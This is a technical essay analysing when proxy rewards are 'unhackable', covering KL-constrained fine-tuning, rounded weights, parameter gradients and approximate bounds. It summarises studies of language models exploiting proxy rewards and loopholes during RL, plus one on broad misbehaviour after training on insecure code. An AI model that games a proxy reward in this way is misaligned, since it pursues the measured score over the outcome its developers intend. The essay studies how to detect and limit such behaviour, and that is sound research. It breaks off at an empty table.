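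Theorem 2 needs a small correction, because *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that it fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. Expected return is linear in the visit counts, so along the line it rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant. Non-trivial rewards can therefore order the policies in only two ways, one the reverse of the other, so any two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable.

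The error in the original proof is in how it counts trivial rewards. A reward is trivial if all policies earn the same return, whatever that return is, so the count should use the number of independent differences between the policies' visit counts. Two policies have only one such difference, so the trivial rewards separate R from −R and every path between them passes through a trivial reward. Three policies whose visit counts don't lie on one line have two independent differences, and the 2022 proof then works unchanged.

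The correction matters for the four policies in the earlier table of inversions. Each is the base policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) plus a multiple of the same change, so they all lie on one line. Restricting the model to these four policies would make the set finite, but every non-trivial proxy would still either rank them exactly as the true reward does or be hackable.

The base model and the tuned model, like any two policies, lie on one line. If neither reward gives the two models equal value, the proxy and the true reward either agree on which model is better or form an inversion, so no proxy can be safe but less detailed than the true reward.

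*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proves a guarantee for a two-policy set of this kind. The method trains a policy on a hand-written proxy, collects preferences between its runs and those of a reference policy, uses the preferences to learn a correction to the proxy, and then repeats the cycle with the corrected proxy. The guarantee assumes that the optimal policy for the corrected proxy is the same as in the previous round, that the preferences are noiseless and cover every pair of runs, and that some further conditions hold. The trained policy then does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. It is also optimal for the corrected proxy, so it does at least as well under that reward too. The true reward and the corrected proxy are therefore unhackable on the set of these two policies.

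The condition that the policy has stopped changing matters because a new proxy usually produces a new tuned policy, so a developer who chose a proxy to be safe on one pair of models would then have to check another. Even when the policy has settled, the guarantee covers only one comparison. In experiments with noisy simulated preferences, the method produced policies better than the reference policy in all four environments. But in the environment for controlling a diabetes patient's glucose, optimising the repaired reward for longer than during the repair process eventually made performance worse. This is compatible with the guarantee, because the extra training moves the policy outside the pair.

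### Proxies that merge policies without reordering them

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification if it keeps every tie of the true reward, never reverses a strict ranking, and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie. Theorem 2 does not guarantee a simplification, because its proxy may rank one policy above another when the two are tied under the true reward. Theorem 3 gives the condition under which a non-trivial simplification exists.

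Let D be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and let k be the number of independent directions that connect policies with equal true returns. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when k is at most D − 2. For ranking the policies, a reward amounts to a list of D numbers. Preserving the true reward's ties imposes one equation on these numbers for each of the k directions, which leaves D − k free dimensions. If only one remains, it contains only multiples of the true reward, none of which is a non-trivial simplification. If two or more remain, we can rotate the true reward towards its negative while preserving its ties, and we get a non-trivial simplification when a new tie appears.

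The paper illustrates this with an environment of two states, 0 and 1. From either state, action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and the discount factor is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: Zero (always go to state 0), One (always go to state 1), Stay and Switch. Four policies can be strictly ordered in 24 ways, but Skalse and colleagues found by computer that reward functions can produce only 12 of these orderings.

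The visit counts explain why. For every reward function in this environment,

J(Switch) + 3 × J(Stay) = 2 × J(Zero) + 2 × J(One).

The returns of Stay and Switch therefore lie on opposite sides of the midpoint between those of Zero and One, with Switch three times as far from it as Stay. For example, no reward can rank both Stay and Switch above both Zero and One. Across all distances from the midpoint, six orderings are possible with Zero below One and six with One below Zero.

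The same equation determines which rankings can become ties. For the ordering Zero < Stay < One < Switch, a simplification can tie Zero with Stay, for example by using a reward function that gives the four policies returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5. It can't tie Stay with One, because the equation would then put Switch below Zero. It also can't tie three policies without tying the fourth.

This agrees with the dimension condition. The four policies differ in two independent directions, so D is 2. A reward without ties has k = 0 and can be simplified, but after one tie k is 1 and no further non-trivial simplification exists. (As printed, Theorem 3 counts independent visit-count vectors instead of the directions between them. In this environment that gives 3 instead of 2, and would wrongly allow a second tie.)

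### Infinite sets with no open subset

Theorem 1 leaves out infinite policy sets that contain no open subset, as well as finite ones. Skalse and colleagues describe two such infinite sets, both built from three deterministic policies A, B and C. Suppose the policies' true returns are 2, 1 and 0, and a proxy gives them 2, 1 and 1.

If the agent can choose A or any random mixture of B and C, the proxy is unhackable. Every mixture of B and C has a proxy return of 1, and A is better than all of them under both rewards. The proxy is a non-trivial simplification even though this set of policies is infinite.

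If the agent can choose B or any mixture of A and C, the proxy is hackable. A policy that plays A a quarter of the time and C otherwise has a true return of 0.5 and a proxy return of 1.25, whereas B earns 1 under both. So the absence of an open subset doesn't make a proxy safe, and safety here depends on which policies the agent can mix. Mixing B with C is harmless because the proxy ties them, but mixing A with C can produce a policy that the proxy wrongly ranks above B because of its error about C. Skalse and colleagues leave open the general question of which infinite sets without open subsets allow unhackable pairs.

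### Which details a proxy can leave out

Hackability in the cleaning robot example also depends on whether policies can be mixed. If the true reward for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is (1, 1, 1), the proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable on the eight deterministic policies but hackable once the robot can randomise between them.

Even without randomness, it is hard to tell which details a proxy can safely leave out. Skalse and colleagues consider a proxy that gives 1 for each room cleaned, when cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. The proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, because any two rooms together are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3, the pair becomes hackable, because the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone. Skalse and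 colleagues found no simple rule for safe omissions, so a developer would have to compare all combinations of rooms, and 20 rooms have more than a million.

The proxy (1, 1, 0) is also not a simplification, because it assigns different values to cleaning the bedroom and cleaning the kitchen, which the true reward values equally. No proxy that gives each room a fixed value can be a non-trivial simplification of (1, 1, 1), because keeping the ties between single rooms forces all three values to be equal. A proxy that scores whole combinations could be one, for example by giving 0 for no rooms, 1 for one room, and 2 for two or three rooms.

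### Deterministic policies are far from the base policy

For fine-tuning, the relevant policies are those inside the KL ball, and a small ball contains no deterministic policies. Suppose the robot's base policy chooses each of the eight combinations with probability 1/8. A policy that always chooses the same combination has a KL divergence of ln 8, or about 2.08 nats, from the base policy. A ball with a smaller radius contains only policies that randomise, so the result for the eight deterministic policies does not apply to it.

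Some policies very close to this base policy have a higher proxy return but a lower true return. The base policy cleans each room half the time, so its proxy return is 1 and its true return is 1.5. Moving 0.02 of probability from "bedroom and kitchen" to "bedroom only", and 0.01 from "nothing" to "attic only", raises the proxy return to 1.01 and lowers the true return to 1.49. The KL divergence between the new policy and the base policy is about 0.004 nats.

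Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. A deterministic policy gives one fixed response to each prompt. Even if the base policy gives each token in a 100-token response a probability of 0.9, a policy that always gives that response has a KL divergence of 10.5 nats from the base policy on that prompt. Developers can make a model deterministic when they run it by always choosing the most probable token, but the resulting policy is outside a small KL ball around the original sampling policy.

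### Rounded weights

The more serious version of the finite-set argument concerns the weights. A model with 1.7 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has at most 2 to the power of 27.2 billion settings, a number with about 8.2 billion digits. Each setting gives one policy, so the model can represent only finitely many policies. Theorem 1 does not apply to them because a finite set cannot contain an open subset, but the corrected Theorem 2 does unless all the policies lie on a line. Strictly speaking, then, every true reward has a non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy that is unhackable on the policies this model can represent.

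Rounding can hide small weight changes during training. Reinforcement learning systems commonly keep a precise 32-bit copy of the weights for the optimiser and generate text with a copy rounded to bf16, a 16-bit number format. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, explain that neighbouring bf16 values near a weight w are about |w|/128 apart, so rounding to the nearest value hides any change smaller than about |w|/256 until further changes add to it. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, they found that only 0.4–0.5% of the rounded weights changed at each step. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They expect coarser number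 formats such as FP8 to hide even more updates.

In one of Gao and Gao's experiments, a single optimiser step raised a model's accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 0.17 to 0.84 when the model generated text with 32-bit weights. With weights rounded to the nearest bf16 value, accuracy was still 0.19 after three steps. In practice, then, finite precision can keep a policy from changing for a while.

But the available policies are much closer together than this experiment might suggest. Gao and Gao also tried random rounding, which chooses randomly between the two neighbouring bf16 values so that the average equals the precise weight. Under rounding to the nearest value, the average gap in log-probability per token between the rounded and precise copies grew to between 0.10 and 0.45, depending on the task. Under random rounding it stayed at about 0.01, or roughly a 1% change in a token's probability,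 which is no more than the numerical noise between the training and text-generating programs. The bf16 format therefore did contain policies very close to the precise one, but rounding each weight to its nearest value did not produce them because the rounding errors added up instead of cancelling out.

Random rounding can narrow the gaps further. If a system drew a new rounded copy for every response, its overall policy would be a mixture of many bf16 policies, just as the robot mixes fixed cleaning plans. Gao and Gao's implementation uses 16 random bits per weight, so the probability of rounding up can take 65,536 values. These mixtures still form a finite set, but a much denser one than the individual bf16 policies do.

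### How much an unhackable proxy can differ from the true reward

Skalse replies that the proxy guaranteed by the finite-set argument is essentially a small perturbation of the true reward, so it is unlikely to be much use in practice. A developer constructing it by the method in the proof would also have to start from the true reward, which the proxy was supposed to replace.

The size of the perturbation depends on how many policies there are and how they are spaced. If the only policies are "always A", "always B" and "always C", the angle between the proxy (0, 1, 1) and the true reward (0, 1, 2) is 30 degrees after subtracting the average from each. That is a large difference, so Skalse's reply doesn't hold for every finite set.

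Adding policies to a finite set can force non-trivial, unhackable proxies closer to the true reward. If the policies' visit counts lie in a plane, each pair of policies earns the same return under two opposite reward directions. With m policies, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs and so up to m(m − 1) such directions, which divide the circle of rewards into sectors. All the rewards inside a sector rank the policies the same way. Three policies give six sectors, and the four in the two-state environment give the 12 orderings found by computer. With 100 policies there can be 9,900 sectors, with an average width of 0.036 degrees. If the true reward lies inside a sector, the only non-trivial, unhackable proxies that are not equivalent to it lie on the two edges of that sector.

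A simple argument, not taken from any of these papers, gives a limit in any number of dimensions. Suppose visit-count space contains a ball of radius r in which every point is within distance h of an available policy's visit counts. Let u1 and u2 be the two reward vectors after removing any component that has no effect on returns and scaling each to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. A step of length 1 in the direction u1 − u2 raises the return under u1 by sin(θ/2) and lowers the return under u2 by the same amount.

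Now compare the two ends of the ball's diameter in that direction. Going from one end to the other raises the first return by 2r sin(θ/2) and lowers the second by as much. There may be no available policy exactly at either end, but there is one within a distance h of each. Replacing both ends with these policies changes each difference in return by at most 2h. If 2r sin(θ/2) is greater than 2h, the two available policies therefore form an inversion. So an unhackable pair must satisfy

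sin(θ/2) ≤ h/r,

which for small gaps means that θ is at most about 2h/r radians.

The three-response example shows how quickly this becomes restrictive. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy matches these for A and C but may differ for B. Every policy within a Euclidean distance of 0.1 of the base policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) lies in the KL ball of radius 0.05 nats. Suppose the model can only use probabilities that are multiples of some fixed step.

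| Step between probabilities | Policies within 0.1 of the base | Largest angle the bound allows | Range the bound allows for B's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | about 180 | 9.4° | 0.71 to 1.29 |
| 0.001 | about 18,000 | 0.94° | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| 0.0001 | about 1.8 million | 0.094° | 0.997 to 1.003 |

The earlier proxy, which gives B a score of 1.5, is hackable even with probabilities in whole percentages. The bound only rules proxies out, so a proxy with a score inside the range may still be hackable. A smaller KL ball with the same step leaves more room for error, because r shrinks while h stays the same. If the ball is so small that h is as large as r, the bound rules out nothing, but the model then has hardly any policies to choose from near the base.

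So finiteness alone gives developers little freedom wherever the available policies are closely spaced in every direction. A language model's policies can't be spaced this way throughout the KL ball, because the model has far fewer weights than possible responses. The bound applies only to regions where the policies are spaced this way, and high precision does not ensure that any such region exists.

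## The objection that a network cannot reach every policy in the ball

Even without rounding, training can move a model only in directions that some change in its weights produces, but Theorem 1 assumes a policy set with room to move in every direction. If there are too few of these directions, the theorem covers the KL ball but not the part of it that training can reach, and a developer has no reason to worry about the rest of the ball.

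### Counting dimensions

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible three-token responses. Their probabilities sum to 1, so a policy for this prompt takes 1.25 × 10¹⁴ − 1 independent numbers to specify. A model with 10¹² parameters has less than a hundredth that many.

A smooth map can't increase the dimension of a space. The policies the model can express therefore form a surface of at most 10¹² dimensions inside a much larger space, like a sheet of paper in a room. However the surface bends or folds, it contains no open subset of the larger space. Longer responses and more prompts widen the gap in dimension. With two-token responses, the model would have enough parameters for one prompt, but not for more than 400.

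Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, start from the same comparison. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs, so the changes in log-probability it can produce form a surface of lower dimension than the space of all possible changes.

The architecture also limits which policies a network can reach. A language model computes its next-token scores by multiplying an internal vector by an output matrix, and the vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) explains that this confines the scores to a space with only as many dimensions as the vector has entries. If the vector has 4,096 entries and training leaves the output matrix unchanged, the next-token distribution after a given prefix can vary in at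 most 4,096 dimensions, instead of the 49,999 possible with a 50,000-token vocabulary.

The mixing argument also fails, because it requires every mixture of two policies in the set to be in the set, and a single network usually can't reproduce a mixture of two of its own policies exactly. If we ignore rounding, the reachable policies form an infinite set with no open subset, which is the case Skalse and colleagues did not resolve.

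### Tuning fewer parameters

Developers often restrict the set of reachable policies further by using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. The correction's rank is the number of columns in the first matrix. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) notes that LoRA at rank 1 still trains about 3 million parameters in Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion. The paper's method, TinyLoRA, feeds a short trainable vector through fixed random matrices. It can share that vector across the whole network, which can reduce the number of trained parameters to one.

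Tuning the prompt instead of the weights can restrict the reachable policies further. If prompt length is limited, there are finitely many prompts and therefore finitely many policies, so the corrected Theorem 2 applies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares prompt tuning with optimising the weights and with selecting among sampled outputs.

A low-dimensional set of policies can still contain very different policies. Morris and colleagues raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. Training a single parameter raised it by about 4 points. The limit on next-token scores is also less restrictive than it seems. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that an internal vector with only two entries can give the most likely token its correct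 probability to any desired precision, for any vocabulary size.

### Comparing gradients in parameter space

The objection is right about Theorem 1, but the local inversion lemma needs only one direction in which the proxy return rises and the true return falls, which is much less than an open set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* states the lemma for open sets of policies, but its illustrations come close to a version for parameters. The agent in them takes a certain action with the same probability θ in every state, and the aim is to find values of θ at which two returns have slopes of opposite sign. In one illustration, this happens for θ between 0 and about 0.3.

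The lemma extends easily to any number of parameters, though the paper does not show this. If the gradients of the proxy return and the true return at θ are nonzero and point in different directions, some direction v in parameter space raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. For small ε, the models with parameters θ + εv and θ − εv then form an inversion. KL divergence changes continuously with the parameters, so if θ is strictly inside the ball, both models are inside it too for small enough ε. The base model is at distance zero, so if the gradients meet this condition there, every ball contains an inversion.

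How likely is it that the gradients agree? For one prompt, the gradient of a return is

∇J = Σ π(y) × R(y) × s(y),

where s(y) is the gradient of ln π(y), the direction in parameter space that makes response y more probable fastest. Suppose a proxy gives one response y a score that is too high by e and is otherwise correct. Its gradient is then the true gradient plus e × π(y) × s(y). The two gradients can point the same way only if s(y) is zero or lies exactly along the line of the true gradient. In the first case, no small change of parameters affects the probability of y to first order. The second would be a remarkable coincidence in a space with billions of dimensions.

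More generally, if the model can move in k independent directions, two gradients point the same way only if k − 1 equations hold exactly. That can mean 12 equations for a model with 13 parameters and almost a trillion for a model with 10¹². Unlike Theorem 1, the gradient test allows exceptions, but when there are two or more independent directions, a proxy chosen at random has probability zero of being an exception.

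*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) derives a formula for the angle between two such gradients in training that substitutes pseudo-rewards for correct labels. The formula covers a group of responses sampled for one prompt and uses each response's advantage (its reward compared with the rest of the group). If no response's s(y) is a combination of the others, as the formula assumes, the gradients point the same way only if the two lists of advantages are proportional. A few different answers to one question will usually satisfy this assumption in a model with billions of parameters. So the network can usually control the few probabilities that a training step compares, even though it can't control all 1.25 × 10¹⁴ independently.

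A proxy can pass a published gradient check and still be hackable. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) multiplies each response's proxy advantage by its true advantage and averages the products over prompts. If the average is positive, training on the proxy should raise the true reward, assuming for simplicity that training changes each response's probability independently. But a positive average shows only that the gradients of the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, and the pair is unhackable only if the angle is zero.

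### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has four possible responses and two parameters, a and b, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

exp(a), exp(−a), exp(b), exp(−b).

At a = b = 0, the base policy gives each response probability 0.25. Raising a moves probability from response 2 to response 1, and raising b moves it from response 4 to response 3. Policies over four responses have three free coordinates, but this model reaches only those in which the first two probabilities have the same product as the last two. These policies form a curved surface that contains no open subset of the policy space, so Theorem 1 does not apply.

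Let the true rewards be (2, 0, 1, 0) and the proxy rewards (1, 0, 2, 0). At the base policy, the true return has gradient (0.5, 0.25) and the proxy return has gradient (0.25, 0.5). A step in the direction (−1, 1.5) changes the true return at the rate −0.5 + 0.375 = −0.125 and the proxy return at the rate −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5.

A tenth of that step sets a to −0.1 and b to 0.15, and the probabilities become about 0.224, 0.274, 0.288 and 0.213. The proxy return rises from 0.750 to 0.801 and the true return falls from 0.750 to 0.737. The new policy is only 0.008 nats from the base policy.

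Restricting the model to this surface reduces the angle between the two rewards, but an inversion is still possible at any angle above zero. The reward vectors are about 50 degrees apart in the full space of policies, and the parameter gradients are 37 degrees apart.

### When the gradients agree

Gopalan and colleagues describe which reward errors don't change the optimal policy when a network can reach only a small part of the policy space. They study training with a KL penalty strong enough to keep the model very close to its base. To a first approximation, two rewards then have the same optimal policy exactly when their difference doesn't affect the parameter gradient at the base policy. With 1.25 × 10¹⁴ responses and 10¹² parameters, such differences make up at least 99% of the dimensions of the reward space.

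That freedom exists only at the base policy. In the four-response model, adding the same amount to the rewards of responses 1 and 2 leaves the gradient at the base policy unchanged. The proxy (7, 5, 1, 0), which adds 5 to both, therefore has the same gradient there as the true reward, but it is still hackable. At a = 0.11 and b = −0.2, the true return is 0.753 and the proxy return is 3.236. Returning to the base policy raises the proxy return to 3.250 and lowers the true return to 0.750. Because the surface curves, moving a few steps from the base policy can change the combined probability of responses 1 and 2, which the proxy overvalues.

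Gradients must therefore agree throughout the region, and even that may not suffice. Consider a model with one parameter t, which gives responses A, B and C the probabilities

0.6 − t², 0.2 + (t² + t³)/2, 0.2 + (t² − t³)/2.

If the true rewards are (2, 1, 0) and the proxy rewards are (2, 0, 1), the true return is 1.4 − 1.5t² + 0.5t³ and the proxy return is 1.4 − 1.5t² − 0.5t³. For t between −0.5 and 0.5, both returns rise until t reaches 0 and then fall, so their slopes never have opposite signs. But the true return is higher at t = 0.1 than at t = −0.1, while the proxy return is lower. The same holds for any smaller step on either side of 0, so every KL ball around the base policy contains an inversion.

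The path argument in the gradient proof rules out this case in full policy space. Here, policies on opposite sides of the peak can have the same proxy return, but every path between them crosses the peak, so the proxy return can't stay constant along it. So if the gradients disagree, that proves the pair is hackable, but if they agree, proving it unhackable takes further conditions. With one parameter, it is enough that both returns rise throughout the range.

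### What a thin policy set buys

Some errors in a proxy do become harmless. If b stays at zero in the four-response model, responses 3 and 4 always have equal probability, so a proxy can misjudge their individual rewards as long as it gets the average right. The same could happen in a real model. If two tokens had identical entries in a frozen output matrix, the model would give them equal probability after every prefix, and a proxy could overscore one as long as it underscored the other by the same amount.

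Unhackability is even easier to achieve in a one-parameter family, because the two returns only need to rise together. When b is fixed at zero, a reward ranks the policies from low a to high a if response 1 scores at least the average of responses 3 and 4, response 2 scores at most that average, and response 1 scores more than response 2. The true reward and the proxy from the example both meet these conditions, so they are equivalent here, although they are hackable when both parameters can vary.

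But everything depends on which parameter remains.

| Parameters that training can change | True return | Proxy return | Relation between the rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a and b separately | depends on both | depends on both | hackable |
| a alone, with b = 0 | rises with a | rises with a | equivalent |
| b, with a = −b | falls as b rises | rises with b | every comparison reversed |

If the larger policy set has no inversion, freezing parameters can't create one. But it can remove the policies on which the two rewards agree, as in the last row. Wahi proves a similar ordering for the proxy gap, which is the proxy return minus the true return. The largest gap in a policy set is at least as large as the largest gap in any of its subsets.

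If neither set of policies contains the other, size and distance from the base policy don't determine which set has the larger maximum gap. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, of which the proxy overrates only the second. One set contains the base policy and a policy 0.280 nats away that makes the second output rarer, with a maximum gap of 0.33. The other contains the base policy and a policy 0.013 nats away that makes the second output more common, with a maximum gap of 0.40.

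Wahi also works through an example with five outputs and a single adjustable parameter, which can shift probability towards either end of the list. The base policy has a true return of 0.3085. When the proxy overrates the two rarest outputs, optimising it over the parameter's allowed range gives a true return of 0.603, whereas optimising over all distributions gives 0.398 under the weakest penalty tried. When the proxy overrates the most common output, the one-parameter model's true return falls to about 0.042. The proxy and true reward are a hackable pair even in the first case, because the true return peaks at about 0.607 before the parameter reaches its limit, then falls while the proxy return is still rising.

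A thin policy set can even do harm when the training data are accurate. Gopalan and colleagues study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. In their example, three responses have true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the model has one parameter, which can raise the probability of response 1 only by lowering that of response 2, and vice versa. If most of the data compare response 1 with response 3, training makes response 1 more probable and therefore makes response 2, the best one, less probable. The true return falls below that of the base policy, however many correct comparisons the data contain.

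The most direct evidence for choosing the directions carefully comes from Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model briefly on clean examples and found the main directions in which this changed each weight matrix's output. During reinforcement learning, they discarded the part of the gradient outside those directions. The task was mathematics with a deliberate loophole in the prompt, and every run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001.

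Ordinary training pushed the proxy reward to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, while the true reward was 0.19 after one pass through the data and zero after two. With one direction per matrix, the proxy reward did not reach that level within 400 steps, and the true reward was 0.514 after two passes. With five or ten directions, hacking did not appear for about 200 steps. Even one direction leaves a trainable parameter for every input of each weight matrix, so the restricted model still has far too many parameters for the gradients to agree by chance. The experiment is better evidence that the restriction kept training away from the loophole than that it removed the inversions.

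Restricting training to fewer directions is not safer in general. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports LoRA experiments that trained Qwen2.5 models on examples of insecure code. At rank 1, the training also caused misbehaviour on other subjects, and the rate of misbehaviour fell close to zero as the rank rose to 64. One interpretation in the paper is that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn the narrow habit by itself, so training strengthens a broader tendency that the model already has.

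### Policies a model can represent and policies training finds

The objection can also mean that training would never find the harmful policies, even if some setting of the weights produces them. Wahi distinguishes the policies a method can represent from those a particular optimiser can reliably find, and notes that a search through a larger set may miss a policy that a more structured method finds quickly.

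Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 parameters with two methods. Reinforcement learning reached 91% on GSM8K, while supervised training on worked solutions reached 83%. The policy that scored 91% was available to both methods, but supervised training did not find it. *Lost in Backpropagation* also warns that a model may be able to express a distribution that is hard to reach by training.

A policy can also be hard to find because the base model gives it low probability, though Wahi points out that training can make a behaviour common even if it was initially too rare to appear in any practical number of samples.

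This version of the objection does not depend on the number of dimensions, and it would apply even to a model that could express every policy. It also does not make a pair of rewards unhackable on the policies the model can represent, because the definition of unhackability makes no assumption about the optimiser. One could define the policy set as the policies training finds, but that set depends on the optimiser's path and, like the set made up of the base and tuned models, changes with the proxy.

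## The view that strict unhackability asks too much

The smallest inversion in the earlier three-response table lowers true return by 0.0001, but still makes the pair of rewards hackable. Many developers would accept a proxy with no worse fault than that. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues agree. On this view, an inversion matters only if it is large or if training is likely to encounter it.

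Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that training may never reach an inversion. They are mainly concerned with policies that have a high true reward and a low proxy reward. Such policies count against a proxy even if they are too complex for training to find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it doesn't matter much that a dishwashing proxy would score that policy badly. Simple policies are more worrying, because training may find one early, which leads developers to trust the proxy, and then replace that policy with one that has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward.

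The 2022 paper suggests two ways to relax the definition. Under approximate unhackability, an inversion counts only if the two policies' true returns differ by more than some ε. Probabilistic unhackability depends on how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order, which seems to require assumptions about how likely training is to encounter each of them. The paper leaves both for future work.

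### Inversions larger than ε

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops the approximate version for agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. Two such models are ε-exploitable if the policy set contains policies π and π′ with

J1(π) − J1(π′) > ε and J2(π′) − J2(π) > ε.

Setting ε to zero gives the strict definition. With a positive ε, the two models may rank policies differently, as long as they never disagree by more than ε in both directions at once.

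This makes a positive result possible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions of the next state. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. The paper proves that no policy set contains an inversion larger than ε if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is less than √(ε/δ). For δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee holds for horizons below 10 steps, or about 10.6 by the paper's exact formula. With the same δ and a horizon of 100 steps, the simpler bound allows inversions of up to 10, on a scale where returns can reach 100.

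The definition needs care when applied to two rewards. Two world models share one reward function, so their returns are on the same scale, but a proxy can have any scale. Dividing a proxy by 1,000 might shrink all the proxy gaps below ε, even though every ranking and every harmful improvement would remain. The version that Skalse and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it measures only the loss of true return. Limiting that loss also rules out larger inversions under the two-sided definition.

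### What a small KL ball guarantees

For fine-tuning, the radius of the KL ball can serve the same purpose as the planning horizon does for world models. Suppose every response has a true reward between 0 and 1. The expected returns of two policies then differ by at most the total variation distance between them, which is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. Every policy in a ball of radius d therefore has a true return within √(d/2) of the base policy's, and the returns of any two policies in the ball differ by at most twice that, or √(2d).

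| KL radius d (nats) | Largest change from the base policy | Largest difference between two policies in the ball |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 (no information) |
| 2 | 1 (no information) | 1 (no information) |

Within a ball of 0.01 nats, an inversion can lower true return by at most 0.14, however bad the proxy is and whatever the training algorithm does. The guarantee requires a finite range of rewards, so it does not cover heavy-tailed ones. It also quickly becomes useless as the radius grows, and from 0.5 nats upwards it permits an inversion between the best possible policy and the worst. To rule out inversions larger than 0.01, the radius must be at most 0.00005 nats. A modest change in probabilities, from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), produces a KL divergence 800 times that large.

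The bound also caps improvement. A policy within 0.01 nats of the base can be at most 0.07 better or worse than it. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a limit of the same form for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It also cites experiments from 2022 in which optimising the true reward produced improvement proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, both for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning. Shrinking the ball therefore lowers the limits on harm and benefit at the same rate, so a better ratio of benefit to harm has to come from a better proxy.

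### Allowing for the accuracy of the proxy

Wahi gives a bound that takes the proxy's accuracy into account. Let the error of a response be its proxy reward minus its true reward, and suppose that all errors lie in an interval of width M. Moving from the base policy to one at divergence d then changes the gap between proxy return and true return by at most

M × √(d/2).

The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to the error instead of the reward. It treats each prompt and its response as a single random outcome, so d can be the average divergence over prompts.

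This also limits inversions. If a change of policy raises the proxy return by G and lowers the true return by L, the gap between them grows by G + L. For a change that starts from the base policy, G + L is therefore at most M√(d/2). In the three-response example, the proxy overrates response B by 0.5 and is otherwise correct, so M is 0.5. The largest step in the earlier table has a divergence of 0.0067 nats, which gives a bound of 0.029, and the gap actually grows by 0.025.

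It also follows that the policy with the highest proxy return in the ball has a true return within M√(2d) of the best available there. With M = 0.1 and a radius of 0.5 nats, it falls short of the best by at most 0.1 and is at most 0.05 worse than the base. The bound without M gave no information about pairs of policies at this radius. An accurate proxy thus makes much larger balls usable, even though it remains hackable in the strict sense.

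But M depends on the proxy's worst errors, not its typical ones. A proxy that is right about almost everything but overrates one response by 0.9 has an M of at least 0.9. In Wahi's five-output example, the proxy that overrates the most common output has an M of 0.95. The optimised one-parameter policy has a true return close to zero, yet it is only about 0.44 nats from the base. The gap between proxy return and true return has grown by 0.39, not far below the bound of 0.44.

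M can also overstate the problem. If a proxy is twice the true reward, it ranks all policies correctly, yet its M is 1 when true rewards range from 0 to 1. *STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances between reward functions that avoid this fault. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards order all policies identically. When it is above zero, it gives an upper bound on how much true return a developer can lose by switching to a policy that the proxy ranks at least as high. It also gives a lower bound on the worst such loss, so a large distance means that some such switch loses a lot of true return. But these bounds cover all policies, and the worst switch may be to a policy far outside a KL ball.

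### How common a rare behaviour can become

Averages can hide a rare but serious failure. If a base model behaves harmfully in one response in a million, how common could this behaviour become in a policy within a KL ball around that model?

Let q be the base probability of the behaviour and p its new probability. The policy that reaches p with the least KL divergence multiplies the probability of every harmful response by p/q and that of every other response by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The logarithm in the KL formula then takes only two values, and the sum reduces to

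KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For p = 0.095, harmful responses become 95,000 times more likely. The natural logarithm of 95,000 is about 11.46, so they contribute 0.095 × 11.46, or about 1.09 nats, to the KL divergence. The other responses become slightly less likely and contribute 0.905 × ln(0.905), or about −0.09 nats. The total is about 1 nat, so a KL ball of that radius allows a behaviour that occurred in one in a million responses to occur in almost one in ten.

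| KL radius (nats) | Highest probability of the behaviour | Limit from Pinsker's inequality |
| --- | --- | --- |
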